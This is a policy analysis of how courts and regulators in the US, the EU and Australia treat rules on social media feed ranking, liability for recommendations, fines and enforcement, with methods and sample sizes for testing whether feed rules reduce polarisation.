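A duty to offer a chronological feed leaves the platform's own ranking in place for anyone who wants it. The duty doesn't depend on the message of any post, so courts would probably apply intermediate scrutiny. Precedent also favours rules that let the listener decide. In *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let householders order a company to stop mailing them material they found offensive. The Court upheld it partly because householders, not officials, judged the mail.

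A court could still strike down the rule because of its stated purpose. Under *Moody*, a state cannot justify a rule by saying it wants a better mix of political opinion in people's feeds, and "reducing polarisation" can sound like that. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the Court also required the government to show that the harms it cites are real and that its rule will alleviate them. No trial of a chronological feed has reduced dislike of the other party, so a polarisation rationale would fail because Congress could not show that the remedy works.

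Privacy is a safer justification for a rule. In January 2025 the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. It accepted that the government's concern about the collection of Americans' data was unrelated to any message. But a privacy rule has to apply evenly. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) the Court struck down a Vermont law that kept doctors' prescribing records from drug marketers while letting many others use them.

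Courts applying intermediate scrutiny also consider the burden on the service. Withrow and Weissmann object that the Filter Bubble Transparency Act would have covered even small services such as Truth Social and the hiking app AllTrails, and that AllTrails could no longer have recommended nearby trails. The House version avoids the AllTrails problem because it lets a service use a person's current location. Their broader complaint, that the bill covered many services with no plausible connection to the harm, is the kind of argument that succeeds under this test.

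The closest case on limits to ranking is *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a September 2025 Ninth Circuit decision on California's restrictions on personalised feeds for minors. The court declined to block the restrictions because NetChoice had not shown that most of the feeds covered were expressive. It suggested that a feed carrying the platform's own message probably is speech, while one that only reflects a user's behaviour probably isn't. Because the answer could differ from company to company, a trade association could not litigate the question for all its members. The court did block a requirement to hide the number of likes from minors by default.

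NetChoice had lost for lack of proof, which left individual companies free to bring evidence about their own algorithms. MediaPost reported in 2026 that the platforms had then returned to court to stop the restrictions. Judges in these cases will have to examine how particular rankings work. The companies often tell the public that the feed reflects what each user wants, but to win First Amendment protection they have to describe it as their own editorial product.

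A rule for adults would be harder to defend than California's rule for children, because states have wider latitude to protect children and a parent's consent can't justify overriding an adult's preference. A ban on personalised feeds for adults would be very hard to defend, and making a non-personalised feed the default would be harder to defend than requiring platforms to offer one as an option.

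#### Quotas, prominence and outside curators

In 1972 the *Miami Herald* criticised Pat Tornillo, a candidate for the Florida legislature, and refused to print his replies. Florida law gave candidates the right to a free reply, printed as prominently as the criticism. The Supreme Court unanimously struck the law down in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974). It reasoned that editors who must print replies may avoid controversy, and that the choice of what to print belongs to the editor even if the paper has a local monopoly.

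A quota for opposing views would almost certainly fail in court. The argument for one starts from *Turner*, in which the Court voted five to four in 1997 to uphold a law requiring cable companies to carry local television stations. Cable companies controlled the only wire into many homes and could put rival broadcasters out of business. Large networks arguably have similar control over attention. But the cable rule applied regardless of what the stations said, whereas a quota would require the government to sort posts by political side. The opinion in *Moody* distinguishes *Turner* on this ground, since Congress was protecting the survival of broadcasters, not adjusting the mix of opinions. The old case upholding the Fairness Doctrine doesn't support a quota either, because it rested on the scarcity of broadcast frequencies.

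A rule requiring prominence for approved news sources would probably face strict scrutiny too, because a public body would be choosing favoured speakers by the quality of their content. A ban on demoting posts that contain outside links is more likely to survive a challenge. It applies whatever the linked page says, and a legislature could defend it the way Congress defended the cable rule, as protection against a gatekeeper that disadvantages competitors. A platform would answer that preferring posts people can read in the app is part of its editorial judgment.

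A mandate for outside curation is legally untested. The platform would have to display a feed that someone else had ordered, which resembles the compelled publication in *Tornillo*. But a user who has picked a newspaper's feed knows who chose its contents, and the platform's own feed would remain unchanged next to it. A mandate that lets the platform label the outside feed as someone else's has a reasonable chance of surviving intermediate scrutiny.

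### Section 230 and recommendations

In the United States, the main obstacle to liability rules is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. Someone defamed on Facebook can sue the author of the post but not Facebook.

Whether Section 230 covers recommendations is in dispute. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), the Second Circuit held that it does, because arranging other people's material is what publishers do. The Supreme Court took up the question in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), a case about Islamic State videos on YouTube, but ruled without interpreting Section 230.

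In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) the Third Circuit disagreed with the Second. Nylah Anderson, aged ten, died after attempting the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they faint. TikTok's For You page had recommended a video of it. The court's reasoning took three steps:

1. Under *Moody*, a platform that compiles other people's posts into a feed engages in its own expression.
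2. Section 230 protects a service only against claims over information that *someone else* provided.
3. The recommendation was TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 did not bar a claim based on it.

The court limited its ruling to recommendations. Had the child searched for the video, TikTok might have looked more like a repository of other people's material. The court also noted that TikTok's ranking used users' age and other traits as well as their actions, so the case fell outside the category *Moody* had left open, which covers ranking based only on users' actions.

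The argument is weakest where it moves from the first step to the third. A feed can be "expressive" in constitutional law and still consist of material "provided by another" under Section 230, just as an anthology can express its editor's taste while every poem in it remains the work of its poet. The Fourth Circuit took the more traditional view in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025). The daughter of a man killed in the 2015 Charleston church shooting argued that Facebook's algorithm had radicalised the murderer by feeding him racist material. The court held that sorting and distributing posts is publishing, so Section 230 barred her claims.

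Defeating a Section 230 defense may not help a plaintiff much. If a recommendation is the platform's speech, the First Amendment protects it unless the content falls into an unprotected category such as defamation or incitement. A New York appeals court made this point in July 2025 when it dismissed claims over the racist murders at a Buffalo supermarket.

*Anderson* also creates a perverse incentive for platforms to abandon their own standards. A company that applies its own standards to a feed is speaking, so it gains constitutional protection but loses Section 230 immunity, while one that serves whatever people click may keep that immunity because its feed expresses nothing of its own. This is a problem for legislators who hope that lawsuits will calm feeds, since the careless platform is better protected against them.

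Liability has a more basic limit for political polarisation, because hostile political posts are mostly lawful and no one can sue a network for making other people dislike a political party. Legislators would have to create a new legal wrong, as California's vetoed SB 771 tried to do for civil rights violations. Withrow and Weissmann point out that the bill would have presumed that platforms knew about the content their algorithms delivered. Section 230 also overrides inconsistent state law, and only Congress can change it.

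### The Court of Justice and control by algorithm

The EU's equivalent of Section 230 is the hosting exemption. A service that stores users' posts is not liable for illegal ones if it does not know about them and removes them promptly once it does. The exemption was in Article 14 of the e-Commerce Directive of 2000 and is now in Article 6 of the Digital Services Act. It covers only neutral intermediaries, and a service that has either knowledge of or control over the posts is not neutral.

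On 16 June 2026 the Court of Justice of the EU explained what control means. Two Czech operators, WebGroup and NKL Associates, had challenged a French requirement that pornographic websites check visitors' ages. The app company Coyote System had challenged a French restriction on driving apps passing on users' reports of certain police checks. It argued that the restriction would make it monitor everything its users sent, which EU law forbids governments to demand of hosts.

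The French court had not asked directly about the hosting exemption, according to Church (2026), in *EU – The end of the hosting defence as we know it*, a commentary by the law firm Linklaters. The Court addressed it because the ban on general monitoring protects only hosts. Its test distinguishes two kinds of algorithm:

- One that merely categorises and indexes information, to make it easier to find, leaves the service neutral.
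- One that goes further and determines, in the interest of the operator or its service, on what conditions, how and in what order the service shows or withholds information gives the operator control.

An operator with control loses the exemption even if it never learns a post's content and no employee ever intervenes, because it set the conditions in advance. The Court left the French court to decide whether the software Coyote uses gives Coyote such control. DeBandt's *Joined cases WebGroup (C-188/24) and Coyote (C-190/24)*, a law firm's note, explains that the software combined drivers' reports, dropped unconfirmed ones and sent out new traffic information. The Court's adviser, Advocate General Szpunar, thought this created a new body of information.

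#### The narrow reading

In *YouTube and Cyando* (2021) the Court accepted that a video platform can remain a neutral host even if it ranks search results and recommends videos to suit each user. The June judgment cites that ruling and does not overturn it. *CJEU clarifies the limits of the hosting safe harbour for online platforms*, by the Irish law firm Matheson, infers that basic recommendation is still compatible with neutrality. On this view, a platform loses the exemption only if its algorithm goes beyond basic recommendation and sets the order in the platform's own interest. Whether it does so depends on the facts of each service. Osborne Clarke's *CJEU Grand Chamber clarifies the 'coordinated field' and hosting liability* (2026) likewise warns that the implications "should not be overstated".

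Osborne Clarke adds that the test may not carry over to the Digital Services Act. In a 2025 case brought by the retailer Zalando, the EU's General Court said that an interpretation of the old Directive could not be relied on when applying the Act, which has its own liability rules.

#### The broad reading

Church concludes that the Court has "largely swept away" the hosting defence, and that any platform using an automatic recommender or moderation system may now lose it. The text supports much of this. Engagement-based ranking orders posts to keep people on the service, which is the operator's interest by any ordinary meaning. The Act's preamble also repeats the Directive's language about "knowledge of, or control over" information, so its wording gives little reason to expect a different result under the Act. Church does see one argument for a different result. The Act gives the largest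 platforms heavy duties in exchange for their protection, and the Court might hesitate to remove the protection but leave the duties.

A month later the Court confirmed the principle in a case about gambling videos on YouTube. A footnote in its press release, *Multimedia platforms* (2026), describes an operator as exercising control when its algorithm has set the manner of broadcast and the order of priority. The footnote omits the condition about the operator's own interest. The press release is not binding, but the omission is a poor sign for platforms counting on that condition.

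The broad reading seems closer to the words of the test, but the narrow one fits better with *YouTube and Cyando*. The two could be reconciled if "own interest" meant something beyond making a service attractive, such as favouring paid posts or the platform's own products, but the Court has not said that it does.

#### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's objection

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, thinks the test itself is wrong. In *New EU Court of Justice Ruling on Platform Liability* (2026), it argues that control should mean control over the content, not over how a service organises it. Every host controls users' posts to some degree, so a broader definition would remove almost all of the liability exemption. A platform should lose protection when it adopts a post as its own, and ranking a post higher does not do that.

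Its second argument comes from the Digital Services Act. The Act regulates recommender systems in detail and still keeps the exemption, which would make little sense if platforms lost it by having a recommender system. EFF reports that during the negotiations, legislators rejected proposals to remove the exemption from platforms that optimise or promote posts, after EFF and its allies had campaigned against them. This is strong evidence of what the legislature intended but weaker evidence of how courts will rule, and EFF itself doubts that the judges would have decided differently under the Act.

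EFF worries mainly about users, because a platform liable for everything it ranks will search posts in advance and delete lawful ones to be safe. Matheson gives a legal reason to take this seriously. A service that isn't a neutral host also can't invoke the ban on general monitoring, so national courts could order it to screen posts more widely than they could require of a neutral host.

A platform that loses the exemption is liable only if a claimant shows that the post was unlawful and that national law holds the platform responsible for it. Church expects these questions to be hard and the answers to differ between member states, for example on whether a network "publishes" a defamatory post it recommends. A commentary from Edge Hill University stresses that claimants must also prove harm.

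#### National feed rules

The June judgment also makes it harder for a single member state to write its own feed rules. The Court held that the country-of-origin principle covers even general criminal or traffic laws when they govern how an online service operates. According to Sousa (2026), in *CJEU*, a state that wants to depart from the principle must address individual decisions to identified services, ask the home state to act first, and notify that state and the Commission, with some relief in urgent cases. The measure must also be proportionate and serve an accepted aim such as public policy or security.

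A German law requiring every large network to give trusted journalism prominence would be a general rule, which the Court found insufficient. The German states can counter by pointing to the Directive's provision that it does not affect national measures to defend media pluralism. Until the EU court answers the Berlin court's question about the existing German rules, a diversity duty is legally safer in EU legislation than in a national statute.

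### The Frankfurt ruling against Meta

A German court soon applied the June test to social feeds. Finanzfluss, a financial education company, sued Meta over scam advertisements and posts on Facebook and Instagram that used the likeness of its founder, Thomas Kehl. Scheibchen (2026) interviewed Kehl about the case in *Es ist nicht mehr diese plumpe Masche von früher*. On 16 September 2026 the Frankfurt Regional Court ordered Meta to stop the infringements and provide information about them, and held it liable for damages.

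Meta argued that its advertising auction is automatic, that advertisers choose their own audiences and bids, and that its quality score checks only formal features such as sensational wording. According to the extracts in *LG Frankfurt a.M.: Betreiber eines sozialen Netzwerkes haftet für sog. Scam-Ads* (Albrecht, 2026), the court answered that Meta designed the auction and so determines which advertisements appear and to whom, and that advertisers can't know whether their bids will win.

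The court applied the same reasoning to ordinary posts. A user decides to publish a post, but Meta's ranking determines whose feeds it appears in and when. Meta writes the ranking rules, the court said, even if it does so with users' interests in mind. That comes close to the broad reading, since a company could no longer defend itself by showing that its ranking serves its users. The court also applied the test to the Digital Services Act, reasoning that Article 6 succeeds the old Article 14.

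The court said that not every social network would lose protection. It distinguished providers that "essentially leave the selection of displayed content to their users" (Hof's translation), meaning traditional forums and, probably, purely chronological feeds like Twitter's original one. It named Mastodon and Bluesky as current examples. Penfrat (2026), in a post on Mastodon, knew of no earlier judgment that had named the two networks for this purpose.

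The court was mistaken about Bluesky, which has had a personalised Discover feed since 2023. Hof still finds the principle useful. If the user's selection is what matters, picking an algorithm from a list might count as much as choosing to see followed accounts in date order. That extension is reasonable, but the court did not decide it. A user who chooses a personalised feed has selected a method but not the posts, and whoever runs the method still determines their order.

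The ruling was not final when Albrecht wrote in late September, and ZDFheute's *Meta haftet für Fake-Werbung auf Instagram und Facebook* reported that Meta was considering legal steps. The Court of Justice may decide the underlying question. Germany's Federal Court of Justice referred questions to it in October in a case that the German politician Renate Künast has pursued against Meta for years over a false quotation on Facebook. *Künast-Klage gegen Meta* (Nicolaus, 2026) reports that the answers could have far-reaching consequences for Meta.

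### What liability would push platforms to do

The Frankfurt remark gives platforms a reason to offer user-chosen feeds even if no statute requires them. A company that shows posts from followed accounts in date order could argue that its users made the selection, and so keep the hosting exemption for that feed. The incentive would last as long as the case law stands, and no regulator would need to check buttons and menus.

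It would not produce every feed a legislator might want. TikTok's non-profiled feed of popular videos in Europe satisfies Article 38, but TikTok still decides what counts as popular, so the feed could fail the June test. Bridging-based ranking and demoting posts that insult the other party are plainly decisions about the order of posts. Under the Act, a platform does not lose the exemption merely because it looks for *illegal* posts on its own initiative, but there is no similar protection for demoting lawful hostility. A platform could argue that a ranking adopted to reduce risks to civic discourse serves the public and not its own interest. No court has ruled on that, and a cautious lawyer might advise against adopting such a ranking.

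A rough calculation shows why many platforms would delete posts before they gave up ranking. Suppose that showing a post earns a network one cent, and that showing an unlawful one costs it €20 on average, because one in 500 leads to a claim costing €10,000. Without the exemption, the network loses money on any post whose chance of being unlawful exceeds:

0.01 / 20 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000

If software flags posts that each have a 1% chance of being unlawful, a network without the liability exemption profits from deleting them all, even though about 99 in 100 are lawful. With the exemption, it can leave them up until someone complains.

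Giving up ranking costs far more. Suppose a network earned €5 billion a year from its European feeds, and the switch cut that revenue by a fifth, as it did time spent in the 2020 Facebook trial. The network would lose €1 billion a year. Buying better filters would be cheaper unless courts awarded very large damages. These revenue figures are invented, and deleting posts also loses revenue when annoyed users leave, but the comparison suggests that the networks that adopted chronological feeds because of liability would mainly be those with little to lose.

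Posts about politics would be especially likely to be filtered out. Whether an accusation against a minister is defamatory often depends on facts the platform can't check, so the software would give it a high risk score. The filtered feed might well be calmer, because people would see fewer accusations, including true ones.

Outside curators would face the problem on a smaller scale. Hof notes that on an open network one company may store the posts, a second may run the algorithm and a third may make the app, and that it is unclear under the June test which of them is responsible. If ranking posts counts as controlling them, a volunteer who runs a feed could be liable for strangers' unlawful posts, which would discourage the curators on whom middleware depends. A legislator who wants outside curation should therefore decide who is liable, for instance by letting small curators keep the exemption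 as long as they remove unlawful posts after notice.

### Legal risk by type of rule

The ratings below are judgments from the cases discussed here. For Europe they assume an EU-wide law unless the entry mentions national rules.

| Rule | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the main factors and weights | Low to moderate: factual, so *Zauderer* probably applies | Low: Article 27 already requires an explanation, though trade secrets need protection |
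| Publish the share of hostile political posts | High if the platform must classify posts, as in *X Corp. v. Bonta*; lower if outsiders do | Low to moderate: it would extend existing risk assessments |
| Offer a non-profiled feed as an option | Moderate: defensible on privacy grounds, weaker on polarisation | Low: Article 38 already requires it |
| Make that feed the default for adults | High: it burdens more speech than an option does | Moderate: it must be proportionate, and national versions meet the country-of-origin principle |
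| Admit outside curators | Moderate: untested | Moderate: it needs new legislation, and liability for curators is unclear |
| Stop platforms demoting links | Moderate: *Turner* offers a competition rationale | Low to moderate; higher for national rules |
| Give approved news sources prominence | High: the state would favour speakers by content | Moderate; high for national rules |
| Set a quota for opposing viewpoints | Very high: *Tornillo* and *Moody* | High: a severe interference with expression that the evidence barely supports |
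| Make platforms liable for what they recommend | High for state laws, because of Section 230; Congress would still face the First Amendment | Already possible for unlawful posts since June 2026; the main risk is the removal of lawful ones |

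## Enforcing the rule and measuring its effect

The European Union and Australia can both threaten a large network with a fine in the billions for breaking feed rules. The European Commission has investigated ranking at X, TikTok and Meta for about two to three years, but by early November 2026 it had not issued a final decision against any social network's feed. Legislators also need to know whether a rule works, but the effects in experiments so far are so small that detecting them would require surveying thousands of people.

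### Who investigates and what a breach can cost

Under the Digital Services Act, only the Commission can enforce the duties that apply solely to very large online platforms, such as assessing risks and offering a feed not based on profiling. National regulators supervise smaller platforms. They also share the Commission's power to enforce, on very large platforms, the duties that bind every platform, such as explaining the main parameters of a recommender system. They lose that power for any suspected breach on which the Commission opens proceedings. Campaign groups can also sue in national courts, as Bits of Freedom did against Meta in the Netherlands.

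In Australia, the eSafety Commissioner investigates and a court sets the penalty. The Australian Government's September draft made the feed tools part of the duty of care, so a network that failed to provide them would face the main penalty. The Commissioner could first issue a formal warning or order specific changes, and ignoring an order would carry the same maximum penalty as the original breach. The final law also lets users sue and sets up an external complaints body.

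The Australian maximum for a company is:

maximum penalty = the greater of A$109.2 million and 5% of worldwide turnover

The penalty is 5% of turnover when that exceeds A$109.2 million, which happens when turnover is above A$2.184 billion. The fixed amount comes from the draft, which set the penalty at 60,000 units. Lander & Rogers' *Australia's digital duty of care reforms* gives the current value of a unit as A$364, which makes the penalty A$21.84 million, and Australian law multiplies that by five for companies. *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (McGuirk, 2026) reports that the Greens secured the percentage in return for their votes.

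The Digital Services Act caps fines at 6% of worldwide annual turnover and sets no fixed minimum for that cap. Ofcom, the British regulator, can impose fines of up to £18 million (about A$34 million) or 10% of turnover, whichever is higher.

| Worldwide turnover | Australian maximum | EU maximum | UK maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A$1 billion | A$109.2 million | A$60 million | A$100 million |
| A$4 billion | A$200 million | A$240 million | A$400 million |
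| A$300 billion (roughly Meta's size) | A$15 billion | A$18 billion | A$30 billion |

Actual fines are far lower. EU fines must be proportionate to the nature, gravity, recurrence and duration of the breach. By early November 2026 the Commission had fined three companies under the Act: X (€120 million) and the shopping sites Temu (€200 million) and AliExpress (€550 million). Stan (2026) reports in *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* that Australia's communications minister, Anika Wells, also noted that European courts tend to award only part of the maximum.

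If an investigation is slow, even the maximum fine can be worth paying. Suppose a network with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion would lose €1 billion a year by obeying a feed rule. If the case takes 32 months, the network keeps about €2.7 billion by disobeying, while the maximum fine is €1.2 billion. The Commission can add periodic payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about €1 billion a year for this network. But these payments enforce an order or a decision, so they don't recover what the company earned during the investigation. Lawmakers could raise the maximum fine with each year of the breach, or make interim orders easier to obtain.

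The American ambassador to Australia, David Brat, argued that fining platforms up to 5% of revenue over vaguely defined harms would push them to censor lawful speech. That objection is reasonable, but it has less force against a duty to offer a second feed, because a platform can't reduce its risk of a fine under that duty by deleting posts. The law's future is also uncertain, since the opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election.

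### The Commission's cases on feeds

The European Commission keeps a public register of its steps against each very large platform. The table lists the main cases concerning recommendations and their status on 6 November 2026.

| Case | Suspected breach | Opened | Status | Change to the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite | Rewards for watching and liking videos could be addictive | April 2024 | Closed in August 2024 | TikTok withdrew the rewards from the EU |
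| TikTok's "For You" feed | Addictive design and "rabbit holes" | February 2024 | Preliminary findings in February and November 2026 | None required yet |
| TikTok and the Romanian election | Poor management of attempts to manipulate recommendations | December 2024 | No final decision | None made public |
| Facebook and Instagram, political posts | Demotion of political content | April 2024 | No final decision | None required yet |
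| Facebook and Instagram, addictive design | Infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations | May 2024 | Preliminary finding in July 2026 | None required yet |
| X's recommender systems | Failure to assess and reduce the risks they pose | December 2023, widened in January 2026 | No final decision | None required yet |

The European Commission took more than two and a half years to reach a preliminary finding on TikTok's rabbit holes. This is a provisional view, which the company can contest before any decision. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the Commission said the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The finding covers both how TikTok assessed this risk and what it did to reduce it. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according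 to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

A similar argument could apply to someone who lingers on hostile political videos and then gets more of them, although the Commission would find it harder to prove harm.

The case over Facebook and Instagram concerns the opposite worry, that Meta had decided to recommend less political content. The Commission suspected that this broke duties on transparency, users' right to contest decisions, and risks to civic discourse. A platform that reduces political posts to calm its users could therefore face an investigation in Europe too. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would recommend more political content again, apparently for reasons unrelated to the case.

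X's case shows how much a risk assessment depends on what the company chooses to include. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, the AI chatbot built into the network, although users had generated sexualised images of children with it. She argues that the Commission should stop platforms from leaving out integrated services at will. A company could also leave a new recommendation model out of its assessment by treating it as a separate product. A statute could prevent this by requiring an assessment of every system that selects posts within the app.

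The delays have several causes. The Act sets no deadline for ending proceedings, and their length depends on the complexity of the case, the company's cooperation and its right to defend itself. Vergnolle adds that European regulators face intense pressure from the US administration to scale back enforcement.

The TikTok Lite case took 105 days. The Commission had told TikTok that it intended to impose interim measures, and TikTok suspended the rewards two days after proceedings opened. It then made a binding commitment not to bring them back. TikTok could remove the rewards without rebuilding its main feed, so the case is weak evidence of how fast the Commission could force a change in ranking.

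### The planned Digital Fairness Act

The Digital Fairness Act would update EU consumer law for digital services. From July to October 2025, the Commission consulted on dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalisation. These topics include features that keep people scrolling, and possibly the personalisation of the feed itself, but not political polarisation. The Commission's 2026 work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The law will impose no duties until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text.

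The new law could let national consumer authorities act against manipulative designs on platforms too small for the Commission's strictest rules. But if it brought feed menus within consumer law, those menus might fall outside the Digital Services Act's ban on dark patterns, which the Dutch court used against Meta. The new law should therefore state that both laws apply to feed controls.

### Finding out whether the rule works

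Comparing attitudes before and after a law takes effect tells a legislator very little, because elections, wars and recessions change attitudes too. The better method is to introduce the rule at different times for different people. Suppose a network notifies a random half of its users of their new choice of feed six months before the other half. The evaluator surveys both halves beforehand and again just before the second half gets the notification:

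effect = change in the early group − change in the late group

If the gap between people's ratings of the two parties rises from 40 to 41 degrees in the early group and from 40 to 43 in the late group, the rule left the gap an estimated 2 degrees smaller than it would otherwise have been. Without the late group for comparison, the rule would seem to have widened the gap by 1 degree.

Australia could do this without making anyone wait longer than the law allows, since it has announced a 12-month transition. The government's published estimate of the law's effects, *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (Office of Impact Analysis, 2026), puts the cost to Australian businesses at A$1.408 million a year but has no figure for the effect on users. The September draft would delay researchers' access to data by a year, which would stop them from measuring feeds before the duty of care takes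 effect, so the government would need to arrange earlier access.

Random assignment of individuals misses the effects that users have on one another. Staggering the rule by region captures some of them, since friends often live near each other, but people in one region also share local news and politics, so their survey answers are correlated. The correction used for posts in the same session, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, applies here too, where m is the number of people surveyed in each region and ρ is the correlation between their answers. If 16,000 people across Australia's eight states and territories take the survey and ρ is 0.01, the correction is about 21, and the sample provides as much information as about 760 independent people. Splitting the same sample across 400 small areas reduces the correction to 1.39 and makes the sample equivalent to about 11,500 independent people. Neither design captures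 changes in what national politicians post.

The evaluator should publish the main outcomes before the rule starts so that no one can pick the most flattering result afterwards. For a feed-choice rule, these could be the share of users still on the alternative feed after six months, the share of hostile political posts they see, and the gap between party ratings. The evaluator should also state the smallest effect that would justify keeping the rule. The Australian draft has a useful provision that lets the Commissioner set the metrics for platforms' yearly risk assessments and requires each assessment to record how effective the company expects its measures to be and why.

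The platform should not run the evaluation alone, and outside evaluators need its raw exposure data and a log of ranking changes.

#### How many people to survey

The rough rule of 16/d² people per group comes from this formula, for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect with a test at the 5% level:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detecting the effect. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times the sample.

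Surveying people before the rule starts reduces the sample size needed, because much of the variation in their later answers comes from differences that already existed. If earlier and later answers have a correlation of r, the evaluator can multiply the required sample size by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.8, the evaluator needs only 36% as many people.

| Effect to detect (standard deviations) | People per group without a baseline survey | With a baseline correlated 0.8 |
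|---|---|---|
| 0.12, the shift in policy views when X's ranking was switched on | 1,100 | 390 |
| 0.03, about the fall in polarisation under the alternative rankings | 17,400 | 6,300 |
| 0.006, an effect of 0.03 if only one user in five switches | 436,000 | 157,000 |

The last row is the most realistic for an opt-out law, since most people in the early group would keep the personalised feed, which dilutes the measured effect. An evaluator can avoid this dilution by recruiting only people who want the alternative feed and randomly making half of them wait for it. If one person in five wants it, finding 12,600 participants means asking roughly 63,000 people.

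Dropout increases the number of people needed at the start. In the trial by Stray and colleagues, about 40% of the people in the analysis answered the final survey. At that rate, an evaluator would need to start with about 15,800 people per group to end with 6,300. The correlation of 0.8 may also be too high for a long period. At 0.6, the evaluator would need about 11,200 final responses per group.

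#### Why a small null result proves little

Suppose a government surveys 1,000 people in each group, without a baseline survey, and finds no significant effect. The margin of error is about 0.09 standard deviations, so even an estimate of exactly zero would be compatible with a benefit or harm three times as large as the benefit Stray and colleagues found. A survey this small has only about a 10% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.03 standard deviations, so about nine in ten such evaluations would find no significant effect even though the rule worked.

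A significant result from a small evaluation is also misleading. With 1,000 people per group, only estimates above about 0.09 standard deviations count as significant. If the true effect is 0.03, every significant estimate of a benefit will be at least about three times the true effect.

### Signs that the rule is failing

Regulators can use platform data to detect some failures long before a survey could show a change in attitudes. The easiest to spot is when a platform formally complies but almost nobody uses its alternative feed. Szymielewicz reports that few people choose the non-profiled feeds offered in Europe and that many who try them switch back because the experience is poor. Citing the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre, she warns that companies can then claim users prefer engagement-based ranking.

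Low use of the alternative feed could be due to the network's design or to people's preferences. If 2% of users choose the alternative on one network and 20% do on a similar one, the regulator should investigate the first network's design. It should also record how people return to the personalised feed. A return after a prompt from the app suggests pressure, while a return through the settings menu suggests dissatisfaction with the alternative.

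The rule can also fail if a platform brings back engagement signals under names such as "relevance" or "quality". A tester can check a chronological feed from the posts' timestamps. If the law allows another order, the tester can take 400 pairs of posts, each pair published at nearly the same time by accounts of similar size, and have people judge from the text alone which post is more likely to provoke replies. Actual reply counts are a poor guide because they partly depend on where the feed placed the post. If the order ignores engagement, the post judged more likely to provoke replies should come first in about 45% to 55% of pairs. A figure of 65% would justify demanding the ranking code.

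The replacement feed may also contain more spam or outrage than the original. Regulators should track the share of the feed that comes from the most frequent posters, the share of hostile posts, and how often people block accounts or hide posts. If these figures rise among people who switched but not among those still waiting for the choice, the new feed is the likely cause, and limiting posts per account may be a better remedy than repealing the rule.

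Platforms may also respond to the penalties by deleting more lawful posts. The Australian communications department acknowledged that services might moderate more strictly than the government intends. A regulator could check for this by having independent reviewers examine random samples of political posts deleted before and after the rule starts. If the share of lawful posts rises, the regulator should clarify which duties don't require deletion.
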